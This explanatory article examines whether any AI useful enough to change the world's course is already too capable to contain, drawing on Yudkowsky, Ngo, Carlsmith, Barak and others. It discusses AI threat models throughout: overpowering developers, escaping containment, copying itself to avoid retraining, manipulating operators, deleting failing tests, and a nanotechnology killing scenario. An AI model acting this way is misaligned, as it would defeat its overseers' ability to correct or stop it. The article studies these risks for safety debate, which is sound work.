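# The claim that any AI useful enough to change the world's course is already too capable to contain

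## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

The claim that any AI useful enough to change the world's course is already too capable to contain comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. According to the argument, a weak AI is safe because it cannot do much damage whatever its goals are, but it also cannot prevent the catastrophe that a stronger AI, built later by somebody else, might cause. An AI strong enough to prevent that catastrophe could overpower the people running it if its goals turned out to be wrong. So nobody can use an AI to prevent the catastrophe and still rely on being able to shut it down.

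Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. He had earlier called the difficulty the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He wrote that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued similarly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), objected that they see only two kinds of AI, one too weak to help and one too dangerous to trust. Most of the dispute is over whether an AI could be strong enough to help and still safe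 enough to trust.

### Two thresholds

The claim compares two levels of capability. The usefulness threshold, U, is the lowest capability at which an AI can do the work that would make the outcome good, though people dispute which work that is. The danger threshold, D, is the lowest capability at which an AI with the wrong goals could defeat the people trying to stop it, given the precautions they have taken. The claim is that D ≤ U, so an AI that can do the work could already defeat those people if it had the wrong goals. If instead U < D, there is a range of capability, called a window, in which AI can do the work and people can still stop it.

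In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this window a "sweet spot". In his version, AI systems in this range can radically improve society's ability to handle the risks of AI, but any attempt they made to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of success. His diagram of the opposing view puts both thresholds at the same point, but he adds that the dangerous level might come first, which is why the claim is an inequality, with the dangerous threshold at or below the useful one.

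Both thresholds depend on how the AI is used. Better precautions raise D, because the same model is easier to stop on a guarded machine with no network connection than when it has an internet account and a budget. U depends on the job. Carlsmith suggests that helping governments coordinate might take less capability than doing AI safety research. If so, a window could exist for the diplomacy but not for the research.

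Treating capability as a single scale is a simplification, since an AI can be very good at designing proteins but unable to deceive a security team. *Bounded AI might be viable* builds on this unevenness by proposing systems that have the capabilities people want but lack those that would make them impossible to interrupt. If capability has many dimensions, the claim becomes that any attainable mix of abilities sufficient to change the world's course is also sufficient to escape control. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that the threshold for escape differs between developers because they take different precautions. Even if a careful laboratory can contain a sufficiently useful AI, a careless one may still lose control of its own.

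### Stopping an AI and trusting it

An AI is aligned if it has the aims its developers intend, and misaligned if it has other aims. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to make a piece of software pass its tests. An aligned AI fixes the software, but a misaligned AI that aims only to get passing results may delete the tests that fail.

Containment means stopping or limiting an AI from the outside, whatever its goals are. Examples are cutting the power to its servers and having a second program inspect every command before it runs.

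Corrigibility, by contrast, is a property of the AI itself, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. A corrigible AI lets engineers retrain it, whereas another AI might first copy itself to a rented server. AIs do not acquire this disposition automatically. An essay for The Roots of Progress traces the reason to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), who argued that an AI will tend to seek self-preservation, resources and power no matter what its final goal is. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to stay on, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off.

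A passively safe system is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals. A chess program with atrocious aims could still only move chess pieces. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky contrasts such systems with a nuclear core, which stays safe only while someone actively maintains the properties that keep it from melting down.

The order of the two thresholds matters because containment works only below D. If there is a window between them, developers working inside it can rely on monitors and off-switches, and can recover if they are wrong about an AI's aims. Without a window, they can either rely on what the AI is disposed to do or decline to build it.

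Even people who think relying on disposition might work are uncomfortable with it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might succeed, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level (interview written up by Tom Reed, 2026, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity). MIRI's leaders have preferred not to build such AI. According to Carlsmith, their position in early 2024 was that humanity should first find ways to make people smarter and leave alignment to those people, which would probably require a long worldwide pause.

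Yudkowsky treats D as a special kind of line because, he argues, mistakes beyond it are permanent. His example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is Viking 1, a Mars lander that NASA had built to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no later update could reach the lander to undo the damage. An off-switch that an AI can disable has the same weakness, since the failure can take out the means of repair. The online supplement to the 2025 book, which a commenter quotes under Barak's review, therefore draws the line at the point where an AI is capable enough to kill its developers or to resist being aligned, and says they must align it before then.

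All of this assumes the AI is misaligned. An aligned AI far above D could overpower its developers but would not. Yudkowsky does not claim that such a system is impossible. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and that he would accept an AI that did the decisive job with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He objects that developers are not on course to meet even that standard on the first critical attempt.

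The claim therefore implies neither optimism nor pessimism. Someone who accepts D ≤ U can still be optimistic if they think alignment is easy, and someone who rejects it and believes in a wide window can still expect disaster because they think companies will fail to use that window.

### Useful for what?

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "useful", which people apply to at least three different things.

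If "useful" means commercially valuable, the claim is plainly false, because a product can earn a fortune without being able to defeat the people who run its servers. Barak wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people used AI systems, and argued that they would not if developers had no strong ability to shape what they sell. Alberto Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) described the stock market flotation of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, as the biggest in history.

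"Useful" can also mean able to transform a science or an economy, and newer evidence counts against the claim in this sense too. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians reported the next day that all the steps were valid. Romero adds that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematics is only one field, and someone could still argue that transforming all of science would take an AI beyond D. But AI has already changed mathematics profoundly, and people can still turn it off.

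Yudkowsky would not count this as a refutation, and he did not invent the excuse afterwards. Years earlier, he had listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with a cure for cancer, among achievements that would leave the problem of dangerous AI where it was. (Whether the proof is a warning that dangerous systems are close is another matter, and the subtitle of Williams's article raises it.)

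He means a third kind of usefulness. An AI is useful in this sense if its work is decisive against the danger from other AIs, so that neither the next laboratory nor the one after it ends the world. This is the only sense in which anybody seriously argues that D ≤ U.

### Pivotal acts

A decisive achievement is usually called a pivotal act. Yudkowsky first described the term in 2015, and it spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definition: "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." He chose such a long timescale to keep people from stretching the term to cover anything that is good or helps a little with AI safety. He wanted a word for the few actions that change the outcome.

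People now commonly use "pivotal act" in a narrower and more dramatic sense. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, a critic of the idea, describes a pivotal act as a single large act that moves humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. According to his earlier post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, people often mean in practice that a team with an aligned AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force, though not necessarily with violence. Yudkowsky's stock example in *AGI Ruin* is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation.

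An act can be pivotal in the broader sense without being pivotal in the narrower one. Suppose an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times human speed. Rival laboratories could still build a dangerous AI. Yet the copies could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment before a rival finished, and Yudkowsky counted this as pivotal under his definition. The narrower sense, which matters most for the claim about thresholds, is one large action that ends the period in which somebody can build an AI that destroys the world. A weak pivotal act is one that a passively safe AI could carry out, and Yudkowsky holds that there are none.

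Buying time does not qualify on its own. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one participant complained that some people apply the term to anything that delays AGI by some years. Another answered that a delay can count if it comes with a plan to use those years to reach a lasting solution. A third wanted to drop the term, arguing that it imposes an artificial break on a continuous range of actions. The choice of definition affects how plausible the claim is. U is very high, and the claim looks plausible, if only a single decisive act will do, but U may be far lower if many smaller contributions can add up to the same result.

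### How strong a claim?

The strongest form of the claim is that no AI can be both capable enough to change the world's course and possible to contain, because the abilities it would need to do the work would also let it defeat its safeguards. *AGI Ruin* comes close to this. In it, Yudkowsky writes that no weak pivotal act exists and that there is no reason why one should. But his argument rests on how much power the job seems to need and on the failure of everyone who has looked for an easier way, and he disclaims any statement about what is impossible in principle. He is best read as describing the present world, and one convincing example of a passively safe AI that could do the decisive job would prove him wrong.

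A more modest version of the claim is that the window exists but is too narrow to hit. Developers improve AI in steps, and one model might fall short of U while its successor is already past D. Developers may also be unable to tell where a model falls relative to U and D, a worry that Carlsmith mentions in a note. Barak's main argument, that capabilities have so far grown continuously, bears on this version. He does not believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after a single further training run. If he is right, developers are less likely to skip the window. But smooth growth does not show that the window exists, because AI could improve smoothly and still reach D before U. Yudkowsky separately replies to Barak that, however gradual the approach, lessons from failures that people survive must still hold where failure kills them.

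Alternatively, the window may be real and reasonably wide, but developers may pass through it without stopping. Their time in the window depends on its width and the speed of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that capability is measured by the length of task an AI can complete, and that this length doubles every d months. Developers then spend d × log₂(D/U) months in the window. A window that runs from one-month tasks to four-month tasks spans two doublings. At the pace Barak assumed in 2025, a fourfold increase every year, developers would have twelve months to spot the opportunity and get useful work out of the AI. If progress were twice as fast, they would have six months.

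This last version concedes the most to the critics, because the obstacle is no longer the nature of intelligence, and developers could remove it by slowing down. Carlsmith sees a case for saving whatever restraint the world can manage for the sweet spot, where AI can make the extra months productive. He also grants that a plan to race ahead and slow down at the last moment deserves suspicion, because racing builds momentum and the people in charge may not slow down.

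## The case that no safely weak AI could do a decisive task

Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, because stopping everybody else from building a lethal AI is so hard that anything able to do it is dangerous. He makes this argument in a few short paragraphs of *AGI Ruin*. He had already debated it for hours with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, in an online conversation that MIRI published. Ngo was more optimistic, but as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out, both men accepted that superintelligent AI might come soon and suddenly, and that a sufficiently advanced one could destroy the world if it wanted to. They disagreed about what people could get done before such an AI arrived.

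Set out in steps, Yudkowsky's argument runs like this:

1. Within months or a few years of the first developer who could build an AI able to destroy the world, several others will be able to, and sooner or later one of them will do it.
2. So the world survives only if somebody uses that interval to stop them.
3. Nothing that people can do now, without advanced AI, would stop them.
4. So whatever stops them must take thinking that people cannot do for themselves.
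5. An AI capable of such thinking could defeat the people running it if it had the wrong goals, so it is not passively safe.

If all five hold, no passively safe AI can do the decisive job, and D ≤ U. The numbering is not Yudkowsky's. He wrote his points as replies to people with different hopes, and he asked readers of the 2021 conversation not to present any one of them as his main argument.

### The deadline

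Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker groups with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. In 2021 he had estimated that the period in which only a very few actors have AGI would last three months to two years in the best case, where people had already overcome many other social difficulties.

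He pictured AGI as software that anyone with the code could make more powerful by running it for longer on more GPUs. A careless owner could therefore turn a useful system into a lethal one without any new discovery. He also guessed that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AI from AI that would destroy the world if someone increased its computing power.

On this view, restraint by the big companies would only postpone the deadline. Even if every powerful actor held back, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a weaker actor could do the same damage. Removing the deadline would require a worldwide halt to progress in both.

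How soon a rescue is needed depends on how likely each developer is to destroy the world. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of doing so each year, the chance that the world survives t years is (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. With five developers and p at ten percent, that chance is about 0.5 percent after ten years. With p at one percent, it is about 60 percent after ten years and 8 percent after fifty. Someone like Yudkowsky, who expects misalignment to be the normal result, will think a rescue is needed almost at once. Someone who expects most developers to get alignment roughly right will think there are decades to work with, and may hope to lower p through many small measures instead of one large act.

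### What the GPU example measures

In the 2021 version of Yudkowsky's GPU example, an AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt all the world's GPUs and nothing else.

He says this would be a poor choice in practice. The machines would have to find their targets all over a complicated world without damaging anything else, and getting so many details right would take far more alignment work than some other acts would. He told Ngo he had a better act in mind but did not name it. Every act he considers strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed. If he named the act he favours, the conversation would turn to how outrageous it was. When people are outraged about burning GPUs, he can truthfully answer that he isn't planning to do it.

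That answer is true only if an easier act than burning GPUs would also work. Yudkowsky makes this point himself. If burning GPUs were the minimum, it would be the correct thing to do and he could not disown it, so he calls it a mild overestimate of what is needed. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, because the system either could not do anything so powerful or, if it could, would not be easy to align.

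He sets the bar so high because a cruder act might only delay the danger. A government could launch missiles at every factory that makes advanced chips, a plan that doesn't take superhuman intelligence to devise. But the owners could rebuild within a generation, and by then better algorithms might let somebody build AGI on the chips that survived. To end the danger, somebody has to prevent the chips from being made again. Even the GPU-melting machines might need to do more than melt GPUs, since developers could switch to ordinary processors or design chips that the machines failed to recognise.

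In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky also gave rough positions for the two thresholds. He thought an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He thought a pivotal act would require an AI noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering, the design of molecular-scale machines. That puts D near the top of the human range and U above it.

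The GPU example is weaker evidence for this ordering than it looks, because it relies on nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky also uses to illustrate how an AI could kill everyone. In that illustration, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then gets an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins, which builds a first tiny factory. An AI that can melt the world's GPUs with such machines can also kill people with them, so D ≤ U is almost built into the example. Whether it is true in general depends on whether every decisive act needs a comparable capability. Yudkowsky says the example only mildly overestimates the capability needed, but readers can't check this because he has not said what the easier act is.

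### Sponges, rocks and reactors

Yudkowsky says that the common proposal to use AI only for some harmless-sounding purpose almost always fails in one of two ways. Sometimes the purpose requires powerful thinking that is not passively safe. More often it really is harmless, but achieving it does nothing to stop the next laboratory from destroying the world. His example is using GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He writes that this would be "cool", but that Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining AGI safety, could still destroy the world six months later.

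Yudkowsky's sponge is an extreme case of that second failure. He made the same point in 2021, after Ngo described AIs with various weaknesses, such as one that does good science for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a week. Yudkowsky replied that everything depends on what people do with the weakened AI, and said he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

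He applied the same reasoning to an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. He said he could write a safe one himself, with a single command that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" That program is safe because it does none of the planning. He thought the danger came from how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. He asked why, if people could follow a plan that would save the world, they had not already thought of it. If the reason is that finding it takes a long search through complicated facts about the world, he argued, then the AI doing the search is dangerous no matter who carries out the plan. He also saw no reason it should matter whether the AI sends a DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person reads the sequence and types it into an email. It might matter if the person could tell a good sequence from a deadly one, but whether people can check such work is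 a separate problem.

The comparison with a nuclear core describes the systems developers are left with once they give up on weak ones. Unlike a sponge, which stays harmless if its owner forgets about it, an AI doing something pivotal would be able to kill everybody or make itself even more dangerous, and would refrain only because its builders had succeeded in designing it that way. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a reactor core does not look for ways around its control rods. But engineers do run reactors, so the need for active upkeep does not by itself make a technology unusable. That need is so alarming here because of Yudkowsky's further claim that the builders get only one try.

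### Earlier versions of the argument

Yudkowsky had worked out much of the argument before *AGI Ruin* on Arbital, an online reference site. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples of "AI" that is absolutely safe and useless for any pivotal act. It also asks which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI could do that act but not certain other things. Yudkowsky's later answer in *AGI Ruin* is pessimistic.

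The same page compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red if the outcome is good and black if it is bad, and the dealing continues until an ace comes up or some other card stops the game. Most AI products are low cards. A better chess program or voice assistant may appear long before any ace, but it leaves the aces in the deck. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Yet fifty such cards would be worth as much as a pivotal one if their effects added up, and the metaphor does not show that they can't. The page ignores them for a practical reason: if people may count small indirect benefits, they can justify almost any comfortable research project as a contribution to saving the world.

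Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the tradeoff as a dialogue. Alice keeps restricting a question-answering AI until it can only prove theorems chosen in advance. A checker reports whether each proof is valid, then destroys the proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says the AI is now useless. Letting it suggest theorems too would make it more useful, but would also give it a way to influence the design of later AIs. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* concludes that people should say exactly how they would use a restricted AI to save the world, because the details tend to show that the plan is either not very safe or not very useful.

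Alice could reply that humanity should build only the safe kind of AI. The wiki page *relevant limited AI*, which treats designing a safe but world-saving AI as an open problem, rejects this because humanity lacks the coordination to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely. The deadline therefore still applies, and a safe AI solves the problem only if it also stops people from building unsafe ones.

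By 2017 the argument had become a strategy for the builders of the first AGI. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, advised them to carry out the least dangerous plan that would keep later AGIs from destroying the world six months afterwards. He judged a plan's danger by the kind of thinking it required, not by how risky its physical actions looked. He considered an AI that searches for ideas within one field less worrying than one that searches every field, and wanted designers to make the wider search rare and subject to operators' approval. MIRI (2017) described a similar plan in a fundraising appeal. A well-run project with a lead over its rivals would build a "minimal aligned AGI", with no more ability than the job required, and use it for a small set of science and engineering tasks that would end the period of acute risk. MIRI said it knew of no project that met its conditions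 for doing this.

The 2017 plan had much the same premises as *AGI Ruin*, but MIRI used them to support a programme of work. It wanted developers to align the AI and make it no more capable than the task required, and thought this was the most likely way to get a good outcome. In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought the task was necessary, but he no longer thought anyone was on track to accomplish it.

Yudkowsky later asked researchers who brought him alignment schemes to specify what they wanted the system to do. The question is useful because someone who has not named a task can imagine a strong AI when a critic calls the scheme useless and a weak one when a critic calls it dangerous, without noticing that these are different AIs. But the answer need not be one enormous task, since some researchers want aligned AI for thousands of ordinary jobs.

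### Why people cannot do it now

The five steps do not quite establish their conclusion. The weakest inference is from "people cannot do it now" to "it takes thinking that people cannot do". Yudkowsky made this inference in 2021, when he said that if the act did not require superintelligence, people could go and do it right now, and that no such act seems to exist.

But people fail to do things for many reasons besides not being clever enough. A town may know how to build a flood wall and still not have one, because it can't find enough builders or because the people whose land the wall would cross keep voting against it. A genius would not obviously help with either problem. More builders would help with the first, and a bad flood just before an election might change some votes.

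Ngo suggested two candidates of this sort, neither of which obviously requires a superhuman engineer. The first was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. The second was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to scare the main decision-makers into holding back progress.

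Yudkowsky rejected both ideas. He said that monitoring every project was politically infeasible, given how countries behave in history books, and that any feasible amount of monitoring would fail once the know-how had spread. He also complained that the AI did hardly anything in this plan, and asked why people should not carry it out now if it was possible. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he called about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

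His more general answer, in *AGI Ruin*, is that people cannot solve the problem now because they are up against other actors who are on roughly the same level and do not want them to solve it. On this view, a lack of political will is a lack of ability. Suppose that campaigners for an AI treaty hire a talented lobbyist. The companies that would lose from the treaty hire equally talented ones, and the treaty makes no progress. An AI adviser of ordinary human skill does not help for long, because the companies can use one too. To win reliably, the campaigners need an adviser that nobody on the other side can match. But an AI that can outmanoeuvre the world's governments and companies can probably also outmanoeuvre the people who run it.

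This is a good answer when the two sides are evenly matched and neither will change its mind, but political opponents are often unequal or open to persuasion. A government can send the police to close a laboratory on its own territory, and it wins because it is stronger, not because its officials are cleverer than the scientists. Governments also change sides when they see convincing evidence. A demonstration of danger need not be manipulation, since an experiment that other scientists can repeat may persuade people because the result is true. Yudkowsky assumes that honest evidence would not be enough. He may be right, but that is a judgement about politics and does not follow from anything about intelligence. Even Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which implies that a political achievement could come close to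 being pivotal.

Yudkowsky's question "why not go do this now?" also has an obvious answer when a task needs more labour than is available. Inspectors might know how to audit every large data centre in the world but need a million trained auditors to do it. An AI no cleverer than an auditor could do that work if developers ran enough copies. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could think of nothing decisive to do with somebody just barely smarter than a human, except to have them build a friendly AI. That remark is about the quality of thought, so it leaves open what a very large amount of ordinary thought could do. A million copies of a misaligned AI might act together, so extra labour is not automatically safe, but the danger would come largely from their number and access rather than from any insight beyond human reach.

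Yudkowsky also relies on the fact that nobody has found a weak pivotal act. This is some evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how many people looked and whether they would have published what they found. Yudkowsky keeps his own best candidate private because it would cause outrage. If others do the same, people have thought of more candidates than they have published. The search has also continued. An index of forum posts on pivotal acts includes one from April 2022 about pivotal acts from mathematical AIs, and another asking whether creating a certain kind of bacteria would count as a weak pivotal act.

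### From difficult thinking to dangerous thinking

Even if Yudkowsky is right that people lack the thinking a decisive task requires, an AI that supplied it might be harmless if it were brilliant at one thing and poor at everything else.

Yudkowsky argues that skills that seem separate share most of their machinery, so a program able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He does not present this as a law. In a discussion of whether an AI could be good at designing nanotechnology without also being superhuman at manipulating people, his rough answer was "Perhaps, but not by default". AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was already doing remarkable work without being dangerous. Yudkowsky allowed that if designing tiny factories was not a different kind of challenge from predicting those shapes, people could maybe do it safely with the program's next version. He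 didn't believe the two tasks were that similar, but the concession shows that his argument depends on an empirical claim about which skills come together.

Another argument does not depend on how skills cluster. Rival laboratories want to protect their computers and plans, and the best of them will do so about as well as the AI's own developers do. An AI that can shut them all down against their will can therefore probably get past its own developers' defences. In many cases it would not have to break out. The first example on Yudkowsky's list of lethal systems in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that is smart enough to build nanotechnology and whose developers have told it to do so.

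This second argument is hard to answer for acts that work by force. Developers might isolate the AI and have people carry out its designs, but that helps only if they can recognise a harmful design. The argument does not cover acts that overpower nobody. Arbital lists a large enough increase in human intelligence as a potential pivotal act, and an AI that helped develop a treatment to achieve this would not have to defeat any rival laboratory. To show that this AI must be dangerous too, Yudkowsky has to rely on his earlier claim that an AI cannot gain some skills without gaining others.

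Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". His complaint is understandable, because the act has to be too hard for people to do themselves, and Yudkowsky treats that difficulty as a sign that whatever does it is dangerous. Yudkowsky offered to discuss the objection, and said that many people are optimistic because they suppose less dangerous uses of AI could save the world. They postponed the subject, and Ngo agreed to work within the framing for now.

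### What Yudkowsky concludes

If the argument holds, developers cannot stay with weak systems and wait. Somebody has to run an AI that is able to kill everyone, and they have to align it first. They also cannot practise the real task. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice.

He would also want the AI to think about as few dangerous subjects as possible. He told Ngo that about 98 percent of the first usable alignment solution would be keeping the AI away from topics it did not need, and the other 2 percent would be letting it think about a dangerous topic without finding a strategy that kills its operators. This is partly why he objected when Ngo proposed alignment research as the pivotal act. It would need an AI that understands both AI code and human psychology, which he considers more dangerous than nanoengineering.

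He said that if a real pivotal act consisted only of proving theorems, it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of one difficult theorem. He thought an AI with a shallow grasp of mathematics and a huge memory might produce the proof without becoming dangerous. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported, which a mathematician found working with Claude, suggests that AI can now supply such a proof, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would save the world.

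The remaining possibility is to do without the AI. In a later interview, Patel and Yudkowsky discussed what should happen if governments managed to halt AI development. Yudkowsky did not expect a few years' delay to be enough to solve alignment, and said he would hope for something like human intelligence enhancement. This fits his view that people should not rely on a weak AI to rescue them, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise that nothing people can do now would prevent the disaster. Governments already know how to close laboratories and restrict chip sales. If a halt could last long enough for that plan to work, the obstacle is a lack of will to begin it rather than the lack of an AI with superhuman thinking.

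## The case that alignment research is itself too dangerous to delegate

People who take up Yudkowsky's challenge to name a task usually name alignment research, the work of making AI systems have and keep the aims their developers intend. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, Michael Dickens, who opposes the idea, describes it in two steps. A company first develops an AI that can do AI research but is too weak to threaten humanity's existence. It then uses that AI to speed up alignment research, hopefully enough to solve the remaining problems. Dickens calls this "alignment bootstrapping" and says it is central to DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans. OpenAI called its version "superalignment".

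The proposal amounts to the claim that U < D for this one job. It is appealing partly because alignment research doesn't involve overpowering anyone, so it doesn't obviously require an AI that could get past its developers' defences.

According to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, thought an automated researcher had to be capable enough to do the research and aligned well enough to be useful without being dangerous. OpenAI had tried GPT-4 and found it not very useful, so the model would probably have to be more capable. Opponents of the plan think developers can't make such a model safe until someone has done the alignment research the model is meant to do.

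### Ngo's proposal

In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he was more hopeful partly because AIs would eventually do most of the work. He suggested faster progress on alignment as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that anyone with enough control over an AI to do that safely should first use it for a pivotal act that needed less alignment. He also ranked AI code and human psychology as more dangerous than nanoengineering. This makes some sense, because an AI that writes AI code could design a stronger successor, and one that understands people well could work out how to mislead its operators.

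These subjects seemed less dangerous to Ngo because they involve solving intellectual problems rather than bringing about outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that everything an AI outputs has effects in the world, regardless of how the comments in its code describe the task.

Ngo then made a better argument, based on evolution. Human brains evolved to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. So we can't infer much about an AI trained on scientific problems from the fact that clever people often want power, and it should be much easier to build an AI that is brilliant at science than one that is brilliant at conquest. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said Ngo would overestimate the gap between the two abilities until he understood what they have in common, which Yudkowsky admitted he had never had much luck explaining. Ngo pointed out that people who don't know how different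 abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

They made more progress by comparing alignment research with theorem-proving, which both thought might be fairly safe. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is more dangerous. People have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world. And designing an experiment means choosing actions for their effects, which is the kind of thinking he worries about. He allowed that an AI would be less dangerous if it only studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that. By this reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported is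 weak evidence about whether AI can safely do alignment research, because a computer checked every step.

Ngo thought an AI might need only a little of this ability to plan for effects. Yudkowsky said the amount mattered less than the facilities needed to produce any at all. He gave the example that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a hundred million. He thought developers should limit how much information an AI can use at once, and raise the limit only as far as the task required, but he didn't think such measures would make the work safe. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, that turned out to work on about 4,000, which suggests that a limit that comes only from training may not hold.

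### "Nonwet water"

In a draft about the debate for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah wrote that Yudkowsky found Ngo's proposal plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky rejected the word "plausible" in an exchange with Shah that November. He wrote that AI systems that do better alignment research than people are dangerous because the work is so powerful, however they do it. He said that asking a safely weak system to do a task powerful enough to save the world was like asking for "nonwet water", and that alignment research was an extreme case.

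He suspected that people stay optimistic by being vague about what their AI would do. They imagine it handing over instructions for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. So he asked Shah what, specifically, a safely narrow AI would do.

Shah gave three examples of alignment research an AI assistant could do. It could examine a neural network and give its internal parts names that people understand. It could go further and rewrite the network as a readable program. Or it could search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, so developers could train the behaviour away or use the inputs as a test. None of these tasks seemed to him to require an AI that was very general or pursued goals in the world.

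Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean three things. The AI might be capable enough to write the textbook from the future, in which case it is also able to kill its users. It might help with literature reviews, which is safe but far too weak. If literature reviews could save the world, he said, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them. Or developers might use clever training methods to translate a network's numbers into human language. Shah said he meant the third. Yudkowsky had always expected people to try this but never thought it would be enough, because better transparency would give developers stronger evidence that their system was planning to kill them without giving them a way to change its plans.

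This objection is different from the one about nonwet water. It puts Shah's assistants below both D and U, and where U lies depends on how hard alignment is. A large number of modest assistants might finish the remaining work if it is mostly finding faults and training them away, but not if it takes a new science of minds. Shah noticed this at the time and remarked that their disagreement wasn't really about the usefulness of narrow AI. He also thought several precautions that don't solve alignment could still raise D. For instance, if an AI only states plans and people carry them out, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough that those people don't see where it leads. Shah thought there was a real chance that such measures would be enough up to the level a pivotal act requires.

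### Why research might require a dangerous mind

Barnett and Gillen's *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024) makes the argument about capability at greater length. Both worked at MIRI but wrote in their own names. They focus on what they call hard tasks, which they say include alignment research. Nobody knows in advance which steps will accomplish a hard task, so developers can only describe the result they want. Very few possible sequences of actions succeed, and the obstacles are unfamiliar and require many different skills. Their main comparison is the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb.

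They argue that an AI can get past such obstacles only by choosing actions for their results and trying another approach when one is blocked. It also has to learn new facts and skills as it works, and it would be much slower if people directed all that learning. The AI that finishes the project therefore differs from the one the developers tested. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training. Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI able to do these tasks will probably have aims its developers didn't intend, and will be capable enough to cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. A project equivalent to years of human labour would also give it many chances to do something irreversible.

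Barnett and Gillen concede that an AI can write fairly simple code well and still be safe. They say such an AI couldn't speed up research dramatically, by which they mean roughly thirtyfold, because it can't design new kinds of experiment or invent the concepts a problem needs. At that rate people do one thirtieth of the work and the AI does about 97 percent, so Barnett and Gillen think the AI could very likely do effectively all of it. That last step is doubtful, because the remaining 3 percent might consist of choosing the questions and judging the answers, which may be the skills the AI lacks.

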